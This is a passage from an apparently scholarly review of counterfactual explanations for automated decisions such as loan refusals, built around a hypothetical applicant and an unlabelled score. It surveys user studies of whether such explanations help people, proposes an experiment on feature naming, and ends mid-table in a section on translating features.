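*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lists small, sparse changes among the usual aims for counterfactual examples. By that standard, raising x12 to 0.36 is ideal. Ana may conclude that she was very close to approval and needs only one small change.

How much really has to change depends on what goes into the score. Suppose the formula is

x12 = 0.5a + 0.3s + 0.2p

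where a is the share of the past 12 months without an overdraft, s is the share with a transfer into savings, and p is the share with pay from her current employer. Ana had four, three and four such months, which gives 0.31. She could have got above 0.35 in many ways:

| Difference in her past 12 months | x12 |
|---|---|
| Two more months without an overdraft | 0.39 |
| Two more months with a transfer into savings | 0.36 |
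| Three more months with pay from her current employer | 0.36 |
| One more month without an overdraft and one more with a transfer | 0.38 |
| Six more months with a transfer, but two more with an overdraft | 0.38 |

For the model, each of these is a change to a single feature. The counterfactual fixes only the total, 0.5Δa + 0.3Δs + 0.2Δp = 0.05, where Δa, Δs and Δp are the changes in the three shares. This gives one equation with three unknowns. If the score were a principal component built from 300 entries, there would be 300 unknowns.

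The count of changed features can also be too high, because one-hot coding turns a single change of employment into two changed features. Sparsity therefore depends partly on how the developer coded the record. To work out how close she came, Ana would need to know which variables make up x12, their weights and her own value for each.

### Linked features that change separately

Suppose the model also uses monthly income and monthly debt payments, and Ana's are 3,000 and 1,200. A search that treats all features as independent might lower r to 0.30 and leave the other two unchanged. Nobody could have these values, because debt payments of 1,200 on an income of 3,000 make r 0.40.

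To reach a ratio of 0.30, Ana has to cut her payments to 900 or raise her income to 4,000, and either step changes a second feature that the model uses. But she would see only the ratio highlighted and assume that everything else can stay the same. If the trees also have thresholds on the second feature, her real new file may get a different vote from the impossible one in which only the ratio changes. She would need to know which features change together and how the model decides after they all change.

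A plausibility check may not catch the problem. *Fair Recourse for All* describes a counterfactual as plausible if its values lie within the ranges seen in the data and an outlier detector doesn't flag it. Each of Ana's three values is ordinary on its own, so the range check would pass them. Only a test of the values in combination could show that they don't fit together, and a general-purpose outlier detector might still miss this.

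*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early proposal for counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, already suggested changing income together with career to keep the example realistic. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) points out that the simpler approach assumes the differences between the two files translate directly into the smallest set of actions. According to the paper, this assumption is safe only in restrictive settings, such as when the developer has deliberately chosen features that don't depend on each other.

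### Meanings and causes that the reader supplies

People who see a number without a label tend to guess what it is. Ana might read 0.31 as her estimated chance of repaying the loan and conclude that the lender wants at least 36%. She might also assume x12 is her credit score and spend months trying to improve it.

Or she may ignore x12 and look for the reason among the features she understands. Her debt ratio is 0.01 higher than Cara's, and her last missed payment was one month more recent. She might naturally pay off a little debt, wait a month and reapply, but with r at 0.39, m at 8 and x12 still at 0.31, all three trees would refuse her again.

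A different neighbour could mislead her more seriously. Suppose the lender shows her an approved applicant with an r of 0.42, an m of 6 and an x12 of 0.36. Trees 2 and 3 approve this person because of x12 alone. But Ana would see that someone with more debt and a more recent missed payment got the loan, and might infer that the lender prefers borrowers who owe more. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) explains that when several features change at once, one of them can move in a direction that would hurt if it changed alone, so even the best counterfactual may give no information about that feature's own effect.

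What would have reversed an outcome can also differ from what caused it. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, reviews experiments about a man who drives home by an unusual route and gets hit by a drunk driver. People tend to say that the accident wouldn't have happened if he had taken his usual route, but they name the drunk driver as the cause. Similarly, Ana would have got the loan with an x12 of 0.36, but x12 isn't the only reason for the refusal. Tree 1 doesn't use x12 and refused her because of her debt ratio. If she hears only about x12, she may not realise that her debts counted against her.

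### A change with no action attached

According to Byrne, when people imagine how things could have gone better, they usually change something that was under someone's control. In one experiment, participants read about a friend who could win chocolates by solving a sum in her head in 30 seconds. She chose one of two envelopes, got the hard sum and failed. Participants mostly imagined that she had chosen the other envelope, rather than that she had been given more time or a pen. So Ana may well expect that she could have made any change the lender shows her. If she can't find an action that corresponds to x12, she may conclude that nothing she does will make a difference.

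Researchers call a counterfactual actionable if it changes only features that the person can feasibly modify. A developer could truthfully mark x12 as modifiable, since it comes from account activity, which changes all the time. That label doesn't help Ana unless she knows which activity matters, by how much and how soon. Under the formula above, even making savings transfers in each of the next two months might not raise her share of months with a transfer. The score covers only the past 12 months, so the two new months would replace the two oldest, and the share wouldn't rise if she had also made transfers in those.

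Readable features can also be hard to turn into actions. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that considers both income and length of employment. An applicant who needs a higher income could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. Taking a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, so they may still not qualify. If they wait for a raise instead, both features improve, and they need a smaller raise than the explanation suggests. Fernández-Loría and colleagues mention a mortgage applicant who changed jobs to earn more and then failed to qualify because she hadn't been in the new job long enough. Knowing what not to change would have been at least as useful to her.

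These applicants know what income is and can think through what a job change would do. Ana can't do the same with x12 unless the lender tells her what it means, and the lender has a reason not to. If she learns that savings transfers count, she could move the same 50 back and forth each month and raise her score without becoming any better at repaying loans. Barocas and colleagues treat such gaming as another example of the gap between features and actions. Some features therefore stay unclear because the lender wants them to, rather than because of a poor label.

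### The Sibyl study

The most detailed field evidence comes from the child-welfare project that produced the Sibyl tool. In that project, described in *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Colorado who screen reports of possible abuse. A lasso regression with 461 features, such as the child's age, earlier reports and court involvement, produced a risk score that reflected how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. Because this model was not a tree ensemble, the complexity of tree ensembles can't explain the confusion that followed.

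The screeners work in teams and spend five to ten minutes on a case. In a trial session, three teams decided real past cases with the score but without any explanation of it, and one team said it wished it knew how the score came about. The researchers then designed five displays:

- Case-Specific Details lists how much each feature raised or lowered the score.
- Sandbox lets the user change up to four features and see the new score. It also shows what the score would be if each yes-or-no feature were reversed.
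- Similar Cases finds past cases with similar feature values and shows a timeline of their reports, investigations and removals.
- Global Factor Importance ranks the features by their overall effect on the model's performance.
- Factor Distributions shows the feature values of past cases with a given score and how many of those children the authorities removed.

Sandbox in effect lets users build their own counterfactual examples, but linked features could make these examples contradictory. The model used the child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no features, such as "child is less than 1 year old", so a user could change one without the others and create a child who was both ten years old and under one. One participant wasn't sure whether the other features would change automatically. The researchers fixed this by merging the yes-or-no features into categories and adding up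 their contributions.

A lasso's score for such an impossible child is still a simple sum. A tree ensemble's score would be harder to interpret, because some trees could place the child in leaves with infants and others in leaves with older children.

The screeners also worried that people would mistake Sandbox for advice on what to do or evidence about what causes abuse, but they thought supervisors could use it to review predictions and decisions afterwards.

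The screeners objected to Similar Cases because their practice discourages deciding a case by its resemblance to earlier ones, which can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The researchers therefore left the display out of the formal study. The objection isn't evidence that unclear features ruin similar examples, since the screeners would probably have rejected clear ones as well.

In the formal study, 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists judged cases that combined synthetic feature values with real descriptions in which the names had been changed. After each case, they marked which displays had helped.

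| Display | Screeners (73 case analyses) | Data and social scientists (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor Distributions | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Global Factor Importance | 0% | 0% |

Unclear features can't be the whole explanation for the counterfactuals' 16.4%, because Case-Specific Details relied on the same features and did very well. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners had little time, that Sandbox helps only people with a specific what-if question, and that its table of reversed features mostly repeated information from the first display. Case-Specific Details was also the default screen, which may have raised its rating.

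These figures show what people found helpful, but the study didn't measure whether they understood the model or made better decisions. Byrne reports that people rate counterfactual explanations as more helpful than matched causal ones, but predict an AI system's decisions no better after seeing them.

### Clear features can mislead too

If unclear features were the whole problem, examples with familiar features should be safe. Three studies give good reason to doubt that.

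Xuan and colleagues tested 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk from health measurements such as glucose and body mass index. A typical counterfactual was that the person would have been low-risk with a glucose of 150 and a body mass index of 30. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. With the counterfactuals, the other statement was about whether the two features mentioned were the most important ones.

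Only 53% judged the first kind of statement correctly for counterfactuals, and 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the second. With three possible answers, guessing would give 33%. Even so, participants over-interpreted counterfactuals less than the other three kinds of explanation. With a chart of how two features affect the prediction, 85% judged the first kind of statement correctly, but participants were also more likely to read too much into the chart. The models were logistic regressions and single decision trees, so the exact figures may not carry over to ensembles, but the mistake easily could. For example, Ana's counterfactual changes only x12, although r appears in just as many of the forest's trees.

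*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes a mistake about causes. Participants advised a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. One group only answered questions about nine factors, including education, an office plant and a rented penthouse. A second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group learned this too and got a counterfactual for each factor. For example, they were told that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

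In the first experiment, with 93 people, the counterfactual group recommended acting on the factors significantly more strongly than either of the other groups. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing counterfactuals didn't significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, so the counterfactuals seem to have changed beliefs about causes in particular. The effect was fairly small, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. Some of them also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, which aren't necessarily causes. With the note, the counterfactual group no longer recommended acting on the factors significantly more strongly than the group that saw only the prediction.

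The mistake is slightly different in lending. Ana's lender uses the forest, so raising x12 would change its decision, whereas buying a plant wouldn't raise Tom's salary because his employer doesn't use the AI system to set it. Ana's mistake would be to think that a higher x12 also makes her more likely to repay. A loan officer who believed that might advise customers to improve their score when they should be reducing their debts.

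The third study, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), interviewed expert readers, eight US state judges, as they made release decisions about fictional defendants. The judges already used the risk tool, a points system based on nine factors such as age and earlier failures to appear in court. For each defendant, they saw the tool's recommendation and then a list of single changes that would have made it more or less strict.

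At first, the judges took these changes for new facts. If the list included a pending charge, they wanted to know what the charge was. Some got stuck because the defendant seemed to have become both more and less risky. Once they understood the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them, because they had to decide about the actual defendant. The second group of four judges received more training, and nearly all could explain what a counterfactual was, but they responded in much the same way.

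Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is part of the reason. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they don't ask what they would decide about a defendant with a different past. The sample was only eight judges, though their reactions were very consistent. A judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one might detain someone because of it.

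Examples can therefore mislead even when their features are clear, but unclear features probably make it harder for readers to notice a mistake. The judges corrected themselves after an explanation because they knew what a pending charge was. Tešić and Hahn's participants rated the office plant higher after the counterfactual, but the rating stayed low, presumably because everyone knows that plants don't raise salaries. Readers have no such knowledge about a feature like x12. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in areas that people know less well, but they didn't test this. None of the three studies compared clear features with unclear ones.

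### What a baffling example can reveal

Showing Ana the example with x12 also has some merit, even if it baffles her. The example is true, and it reveals that a score nobody has explained to her was enough to decide the loan.

A label that is easier to read could even make things worse. If the lender replaced "x12" with "not enough savings", Ana would understand it immediately but be misled, because under the formula above she loses more points for overdrafts than for missing savings transfers.

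US credit rules, as Barocas and colleagues described them in 2019, require lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal without omitting any principal one. The rules don't define a principal reason precisely. One method in the official guidance is to find the factors on which an applicant falls furthest below people who only just qualified. This method assumes a scorecard with points for each factor, so for a forest the lender would need a substitute for points, such as the distance in spreads. Suppose people who just qualify average 0.33 on r, 14 on m and 0.38 on x12. With the spreads used earlier, Ana is 0.70 spreads worse on r, 0.58 on m and only 0.14 on x12. In a model with dozens of features, x12 might be left off a list of four reasons, even though a small change to it would have reversed the decision. The notice would be easier to read than the counterfactual, and Ana would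 learn from it that her debts counted against her, but not that the model relied on x12.

Whether such exposure helps depends on who sees it. One of the eight judges said that if a small hypothetical change caused a large jump in the recommendation, they would question the underlying maths and ask someone to explain it. In Colorado, county officials wanted to use Similar Cases to investigate unusual predictions, and the screener who couldn't believe that missing dates of birth were protective had found something a developer should look into. But Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners used explanations to correct errors in the model's logic. The screeners were short of time and analysed every case themselves anyway, so they tended to disregard the model's score when they thought it was wrong.

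## What experiments with users have found

Experiments with readers measure at least four different things:

- liking: whether people find an explanation satisfying, helpful or trustworthy
- understanding: whether they know which features mattered and how
- predicting the model: whether they can tell what it would decide about a new case
- deciding well: whether their own decisions improve

A loan officer could like the comparison between Ana and Cara and learn from it that x12 mattered, but still be unable to predict the forest's decision on the next applicant. Even an officer who could predict the forest perfectly would make bad loans if she followed it when it was wrong.

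Most researchers who propose methods for finding counterfactuals don't test them with users. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any test with users and about 7% tested a specific property of the proposed method.

### A task people know and a task they don't

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared similar and counterfactual examples on two tasks. In one, 782 people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether spruce and fir were the main trees in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the subject of the first task.

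Each participant worked on 32 cases. They made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation with the model's prediction. The others saw one of four kinds:

- feature importance, which ranks the features by their effect on the model overall
- feature contribution, which lists how far each feature pushed this prediction up or down
- nearest neighbours
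- counterfactuals

Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it appropriately. Appropriate trust means accepting the model's correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones.

The explanations worked very differently on the two tasks. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Wang and Yin's extended version from 2022, covers three experiments and two models of different complexity. Many of the explanations met none of the three criteria when people knew little about the subject. On the more familiar task, feature contribution met more of the criteria than the other explanations did, even with the complex model.

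According to the summary in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), counterfactuals improved people's measured understanding on the reoffending task about as much as feature importance did. On the forest task, counterfactuals improved only people's sense that they understood.

This difference could come from the features or from readers' limited knowledge of forests in general. Anyone can read an elevation of 3,179 metres, but few people know which trees grow there, so they can't connect the feature with the outcome. People who know little about forests also start with worse guesses and are less likely to notice a strange prediction, whatever the features are called.

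### Categories and numbers

Warren and colleagues tested whether people learn more easily from some kinds of feature than from others. Participants used an app called SafeLimit, which predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Its inputs are two categories (gender, and a full or empty stomach) and three numbers (units of alcohol, body weight and minutes spent drinking). The app made its predictions with the Widmark equation, a common approximation for blood alcohol, instead of a trained model.

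In a training phase, 127 people judged 40 cases each and learned the app's answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. A second group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group read only the app's answer. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback. The table gives the average accuracy over both phases and the total scores on two questionnaires.

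| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions significantly better than the control group, but only by 4.6 percentage points. Warren and colleagues report d = 0.22, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. Their printed means and standard deviations give about 0.57, so it's unclear how they calculated 0.22.

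People's accuracy didn't differ significantly between counterfactuals and causal explanations, but counterfactuals scored higher on satisfaction (d = 0.76) and trust (d = 0.88).

The type of feature made a bigger difference than the type of explanation. In each test case, the researchers told participants which feature to consider. Accuracy was much higher for gender than for weight or drinking time (d = 0.96 for both). Between the training phase and the test, participants improved on the categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, but not on any of the three numeric features. This pattern was similar in all three groups, so the explanations don't seem to have caused the improvement. Participants probably learned more from practice with the categorical features.

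Warren and colleagues suspect that accuracy depends on how many values a feature takes. Accuracy in the test fell as the number of values rose, from two each for gender and stomach fullness to 36 for weight and 60 for drinking time. If they are right, Ana's debt ratio, which the lender records to two decimal places, is also hard to learn from, even though she knows what it means. x12 would have the same problem, in addition to having no label.

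### The same numbers under different names

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, came closer to testing the effect of a feature's meaning. They renamed the features in cases from SafeLimit to create ChemSafe, an app that supposedly predicts whether a chemical is safe to handle.

| SafeLimit | ChemSafe |
|---|---|
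| Units of alcohol | pH |
| Body weight in kilograms | Occupational exposure limit in parts per million |
| Minutes spent drinking | Minutes of exposure |
| Empty or full stomach | PNEC rating EC10 or EC50 |
| Male or female | Air pollution rating e-01 or e-00 |

The apps used the same values and decision logic but different feature names, familiar in one and chemical in the other. In the first experiment, 177 people saw 16 cases from one of the apps, each with the decision and either a counterfactual or a causal explanation. They then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases. They were right 66% of the time with the familiar names and 56% with the chemical names, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

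The partial eta squared for familiarity was 0.14, which means that familiarity accounted for about 14% of the variation in accuracy that the other factors left unexplained. In the familiar version, people also found the explanations more helpful and felt more confident in their answers. They again preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations, but counterfactuals again didn't make them more accurate.

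In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that each new case was about them and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's in 63% of the familiar cases and 57% of the unfamiliar ones. This time counterfactuals helped slightly more than causal explanations (partial eta squared 0.03).

However, counterfactuals worked better when the app's answer was reassuring, and causal explanations worked better when it was a warning. Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn most from the explanation that mentions the bad outcome. For a driver under the limit, that is the counterfactual, which describes how they could have been over it. Ana's counterfactual describes the good outcome instead, because it shows how her refusal could have been an approval. Causal explanations worked better in the equivalent case of a driver over the limit, although deciding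 whether to drive is quite different from planning a loan application.

The last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, reversed every decision, so the app wrongly classed someone who had drunk a lot on an empty stomach as under the limit. People now judged the explanations less helpful and matched the app's decisions less often when the features had familiar names than when they had chemical names.

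This reversal suggests that much of the familiar group's advantage came from what they already believed about alcohol. People don't need an example to learn that drinking more makes them more likely to be over the limit. A loan officer who reads "debt ratio" will similarly assume that lower is better. That assumption helps her predict the decisions of a sensible model, but it could stop her from noticing that a forest had learned something odd.

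Some of the errors on ChemSafe may also have come from a misleading name rather than from names without meaning. For a given amount of alcohol, a longer drinking session lowers the estimate, because the body has more time to break the alcohol down. If ChemSafe kept exactly the same logic, more minutes of exposure made a chemical safer, which is the reverse of what most people would expect.

### Finding the decisive feature

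A 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues shows that the different outcomes do not always change together. It used a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some participants saw rules that explained the advice by contrasting it with an alternative, others saw contrasting examples, and a control group saw no explanation.

As Warren and colleagues summarise the results, people who saw rules were better at identifying the feature that decided the advice. They also felt they understood the system better than the control group did. But neither the rules nor the examples helped people predict the system's advice, and participants tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong.

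Identifying the decisive feature is easier than predicting the model's decisions, because the feature appears in the rule. Ana could pass a test that asks for the decisive feature by answering "x12". To predict the forest's decision on another applicant, she would also need to know the threshold and when the other features matter.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, point out two limitations of this kind of study. The researchers in these studies wrote the explanations themselves, so participants never saw the unhelpful ones that a real method sometimes produces. Participants also studied a fixed set of cases, although people may learn more when they can act and see what happens.

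### Plants that nobody has heard of

Kuhl and colleagues designed an online game to avoid both problems. Players feed a group of aliens called shubs up to six leaves from each of five plants. A good mixture makes the group grow and a bad one makes it shrink. The plants differ only in colour, so no player can know in advance which ones are healthy.

Players start with 20 shubs and make 12 feeding decisions. After every second decision, they see a summary of their last two choices. Half the players also see a counterfactual for each choice, a different mixture that would have worked better. A program computes the counterfactuals from a single decision tree that predicts growth.

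In the first experiment, growth rose with the number of leaves from plant 2 (up to five), but only if the mixture had one or two leaves from plant 4 and at least four from plant 5. Players without counterfactuals learned very little, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which only plants 2 and 4 mattered. Each experiment recruited 45 people, and after quality checks 39 remained in the first and 43 in the second. Kuhl and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals improved both how well people played and how usable they found the feedback.

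This is the best evidence that an example can teach people something even when its features have no prior meaning. But a leaf is much clearer than x12. Players can see leaves, count them and change their number at will, and they find out within seconds whether a change worked. The plants lack meaning only in that players don't know beforehand how they relate to the outcome. Ana can't see what x12 is or change it directly, and she gets one decision instead of the players' twelve.

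The same team used the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022). One group saw the closest mixture that would have done better, and another saw mixtures that also had to be plausible. Players learned more from the closest ones. The setting matters, because nobody can tell whether a mixture of alien plants is unusual. Requiring plausibility therefore moved the example further away without making it more believable. Plausibility may still matter for loans, where a knowledgeable reader might dismiss an example applicant with an impossible combination of income and debt.

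*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactuals did not significantly improve understanding or trust compared with no explanation when they gave a single value for each changed feature, but did when they gave ranges of values.

### Whether examples improve decisions

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested counterfactuals from a real tree ensemble. They trained gradient-boosted trees to predict reoffending from six plain features: age, earlier convictions, two kinds of juvenile charge, the type of offence and whether it was a felony. Then 559 people each estimated the risk for 30 defendants.

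The researchers scored every estimate by its squared distance from what really happened. From these scores they computed a gain for each group:

gain = (group's score − score without the model) / (model's own score − score without the model)

A gain of 0 means people did no better than participants who never saw the model's prediction, and a gain of 1 means they did as well as the model.

| What participants saw besides the defendant's profile | Gain |
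|---|---|
| The model's risk score | 0.56 |
| Risk score and all feature contributions | 0.54 |
| Risk score and the strongest contribution in each direction | 0.47 |
| Risk score and three counterfactuals that could change any feature | 0.45 |
| Risk score and three counterfactuals that could change only age, convictions and felony status | 0.38 |

Every group that saw the model's prediction did better than the people who didn't, but no explanation improved significantly on showing the risk score alone. Counterfactuals produced the smallest gains. Features without meaning can't be the main reason, because participants knew what a conviction is. Some participants complained that the examples were too far from the actual defendant, with extreme ages or very high numbers of convictions. The examples came from DiCE, which often fails to find the closest counterfactual, so an exact search might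 have done better.

Counterfactuals helped only when the model's prediction was wrong. In those cases, people who had seen the unrestricted counterfactuals made better estimates than people who had seen only the risk score. They were also the only group whose opinions of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. Ibrahim and colleagues ran many comparisons, so one or two positive results could be due to chance, but counterfactuals could plausibly help by revealing strange behaviour in the model. One participant noticed that the model would have given a defendant a lower score for having more juvenile charges. Readers can see that this is strange because they know what the feature means, and they could not object to an example saying that a higher x12 lowers the risk.

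In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications. The six conditions were no AI, AI without an explanation, and AI with examples, feature-based explanations, rules or counterfactuals.

Participants found the counterfactuals less understandable, but the counterfactuals improved the overall accuracy of their decisions. When the AI was right, people who saw counterfactuals relied on it more and reported less mental effort. Feature-based explanations didn't improve accuracy compared with the other conditions.

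This result is encouraging for counterfactuals, but higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Suppose a model is right about 80% of applicants and a loan officer working alone is right about 65%. If an explanation just leads her to agree with the model every time, her accuracy rises to 80%, although she has learned nothing and now repeats all its mistakes. To rule this out, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong.

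Similar examples have helped people most when the data are images. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 501 people decided which mushrooms were safe to pick with help from an image classifier. Nearest neighbours improved their decisions more than heat maps of the important image regions or lists of the visual concepts the classifier detected. The explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a correct one.

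People can compare two photographs of mushrooms by eye, so this good result probably doesn't carry over to a neighbour who differs from Ana mainly in x12.

Across studies, explanations have little or no effect on average. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled earlier experiments and found no effect on people's performance from adding explanations to an AI's predictions. Explanations may still help on some tasks and harm on others, as Wang and Yin's results would lead us to expect.

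### What ratings and computed scores tell us

People's opinions of an explanation are much easier to collect than evidence of what they learned from it, but they are a poor substitute. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who rated the explanations as more useful didn't make better estimates. Cau and Spano found that the explanations people understood least were the ones that improved their decisions.

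People can sometimes judge accurately how well they understand a model's decisions. VanNostrand and colleagues showed 252 people loan decisions by a random forest with four features (the incomes of the applicant and co-applicant, the loan amount and the loan term). People who felt they understood the decisions, and who answered more confidently, also gave more correct answers. All four features are familiar quantities, which may have made it easier for people to notice when they were confused. If a feature were called x12, someone who mistook it for a credit score would feel confident despite misunderstanding the decision.

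Letting a program score the example, without asking anybody, takes even less effort. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether such scores match human ratings. They trained boosted trees on three datasets (poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease) and selected 85 counterfactuals. 167 people each rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction.

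The researchers also computed seven common scores for every counterfactual:

- the number of changed features
- the distance from the original case
- the distance from the nearest training cases
- how unrelated the changed features are to each other
- how strongly a second model agrees with the new decision
- whether the example is closer to cases of its new class than to other classes (the trust score)
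- how much of the model's reliance on its top five features the changed features account for

Only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating across all 85 examples, and the correlation was just 0.31. The correlations for the other six scores were all between −0.1 and 0.1. Combining the scores didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of model, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average every time.

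The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings. For obesity, ratings correlated positively with how unrelated the changed features were and how much of the model's reasoning they covered. For heart disease, no score correlated with the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity.

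That reading depends on the direction of the scale. Participants answered from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the answers before computing the correlations. If the researchers didn't reverse them, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms. The overall finding of a weak match holds either way. But with only 25 to 30 examples per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so it may have missed moderate ones.

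Liedeker and colleagues chose datasets with intuitive features, such as a fishy smell or a green cap, and the scores still did not match people's ratings. The seven scores would not help detect unclear features either, because they don't depend on what a feature means. Replacing "odour: fishy" with a code would leave all of them unchanged.

### What the experiments isolate

These experiments show that people do worse on unfamiliar tasks, but not how much of this is due to the features. Wang and Yin's two tasks differ in subject, outcomes and cases as well as features. Celar and Byrne kept the values and the logic the same, but they changed every feature name at once, along with the story and the possible answers. They also had no group that saw the decisions without any explanation, so their results show that people predicted SafeLimit's decisions better than ChemSafe's, but not whether SafeLimit's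 explanations helped more.

Rossberg and colleagues' comparison of forests with more and less understandable features has a different problem. Each forest used its own set of features, so the model changed along with the explanation. Neither the Sibyl project nor the study by Xuan and colleagues compared clear and unclear versions of the same features.

The experiments also leave out the most relevant case, a tree ensemble with strange features. Those by Ibrahim, VanNostrand and Liedeker and their colleagues used ensembles, but all with features that most people can understand. The experiments with strange features used an equation or a single tree.

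The model determines how well an example generalises, even though a participant sees only two rows of a table. Under the Widmark equation, an extra drink always raises the estimate, so participants can learn a rule that holds for everybody from one example. In Ana's forest, lowering r to 0.35 is enough for an otherwise identical applicant whose last missed payment was 13 months ago, but not for Ana. The Alien Zoo had a dependence of this kind, and players without counterfactuals learned very little when three plants mattered together. Unclear names might be more harmful when people have to learn such combinations, but no study has tested this.

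### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only the names or descriptions of features while keeping the model, cases, examples and rest of the task the same, though such an experiment would not be hard to run.

The researchers could train a tree ensemble on real loans, using features that have accurate, simple descriptions. One group of participants would see a feature as "debt payments divided by income", and the other would see it as "x12". Both groups would read the same story about a lender, look at the same applicants and choose between the same two answers. Hiding the meaning of a clear feature is better than starting with an obscure one, such as a principal component, which may have no accurate plain name.

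Within each group, some people would see examples and others only the decisions. The main result would be a difference between two differences:

effect of clear names on learning = (clear, with examples − clear, without) − (coded, with examples − coded, without)

Suppose that examples raise accuracy from 70% to 76% when features have clear names, and from 55% to 56% when they have codes instead. The two groups with examples differ by 20 points, but 15 of these come from what people already know about debt. Clear names add only 5 points to the benefit of the examples. Celar and Byrne's design can't separate these two effects.

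The researchers could separate the effect of an unreadable name from the effect of an unreadable number by also showing standardised values, such as 0.8 for a ratio of 0.40. This would not change any of a tree ensemble's decisions, because trees use only the order of the values. The nearest neighbours would also stay the same if every difference were divided by the feature's spread.

The experiment would need a few more versions to cover all three ways a feature can fail. One group could get a readable name without a scale, such as "account activity score". Another could get the name, the usual range and the formula, and a third could also learn why the lender thinks the feature is related to repayment. Comparing each version with the next would show which information is worth adding.

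Some of the cases should go against people's expectations, as in Celar and Byrne's last two experiments. Otherwise, people who see clear feature names could do well by guessing what a sensible lender would do, without looking at the examples. Researchers should also test similar and counterfactual examples separately, because readers have to judge overall closeness with similar examples and follow a single change with counterfactual ones.

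To measure outcomes, a study could ask participants to rate the examples, name the features that mattered, predict the model's decisions on new applicants, and decide about applicants whose repayment record is known. Participants playing Ana could choose what to do before they reapply, and the researchers could run the resulting file through the model. Every question should allow the answer "cannot tell from this", because people may otherwise guess what x12 means.

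The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Suppose accuracy varies between people as much as in Warren and colleagues' study, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and examples with clear names raise accuracy by the same 4.6 points. If coded names removed this benefit, the researchers would need about 95 people in each of the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If coded names only halved the benefit, they would need about 380 per group, or roughly 1,500 people in total. Warren and colleagues had 41 to 43 per group, and Celar and Byrne had 40 to 48 in their first experiment.

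## Translating model features into terms readers know

A lender can make its examples easier to read without waiting for that experiment. It can convert features back into ordinary terms for display, group numbers into familiar categories, restrict the search so that linked features stay consistent, or search for changes to the applicant's raw record. These repairs don't change the model, so the forest will keep applying any strange rule it has learned.

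### Undoing the data preparation

Many of the steps that make features hard to read are reversible. A one-hot code still identifies the category, and the lender can convert a standardised value back to its original units. It needs to reverse these steps mainly for made-up examples, because if it shows Ana a real applicant such as Cara, it can look up the entries in Cara's original file.

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents open-source software that automates the conversions. The developer lists the steps that the data goes through and marks which ones the model needs and which ones help readers. After computing an explanation, the software reverses the steps that made the features harder to read. The table shows how it treats examples.

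| Step in the data preparation | What the reader sees |
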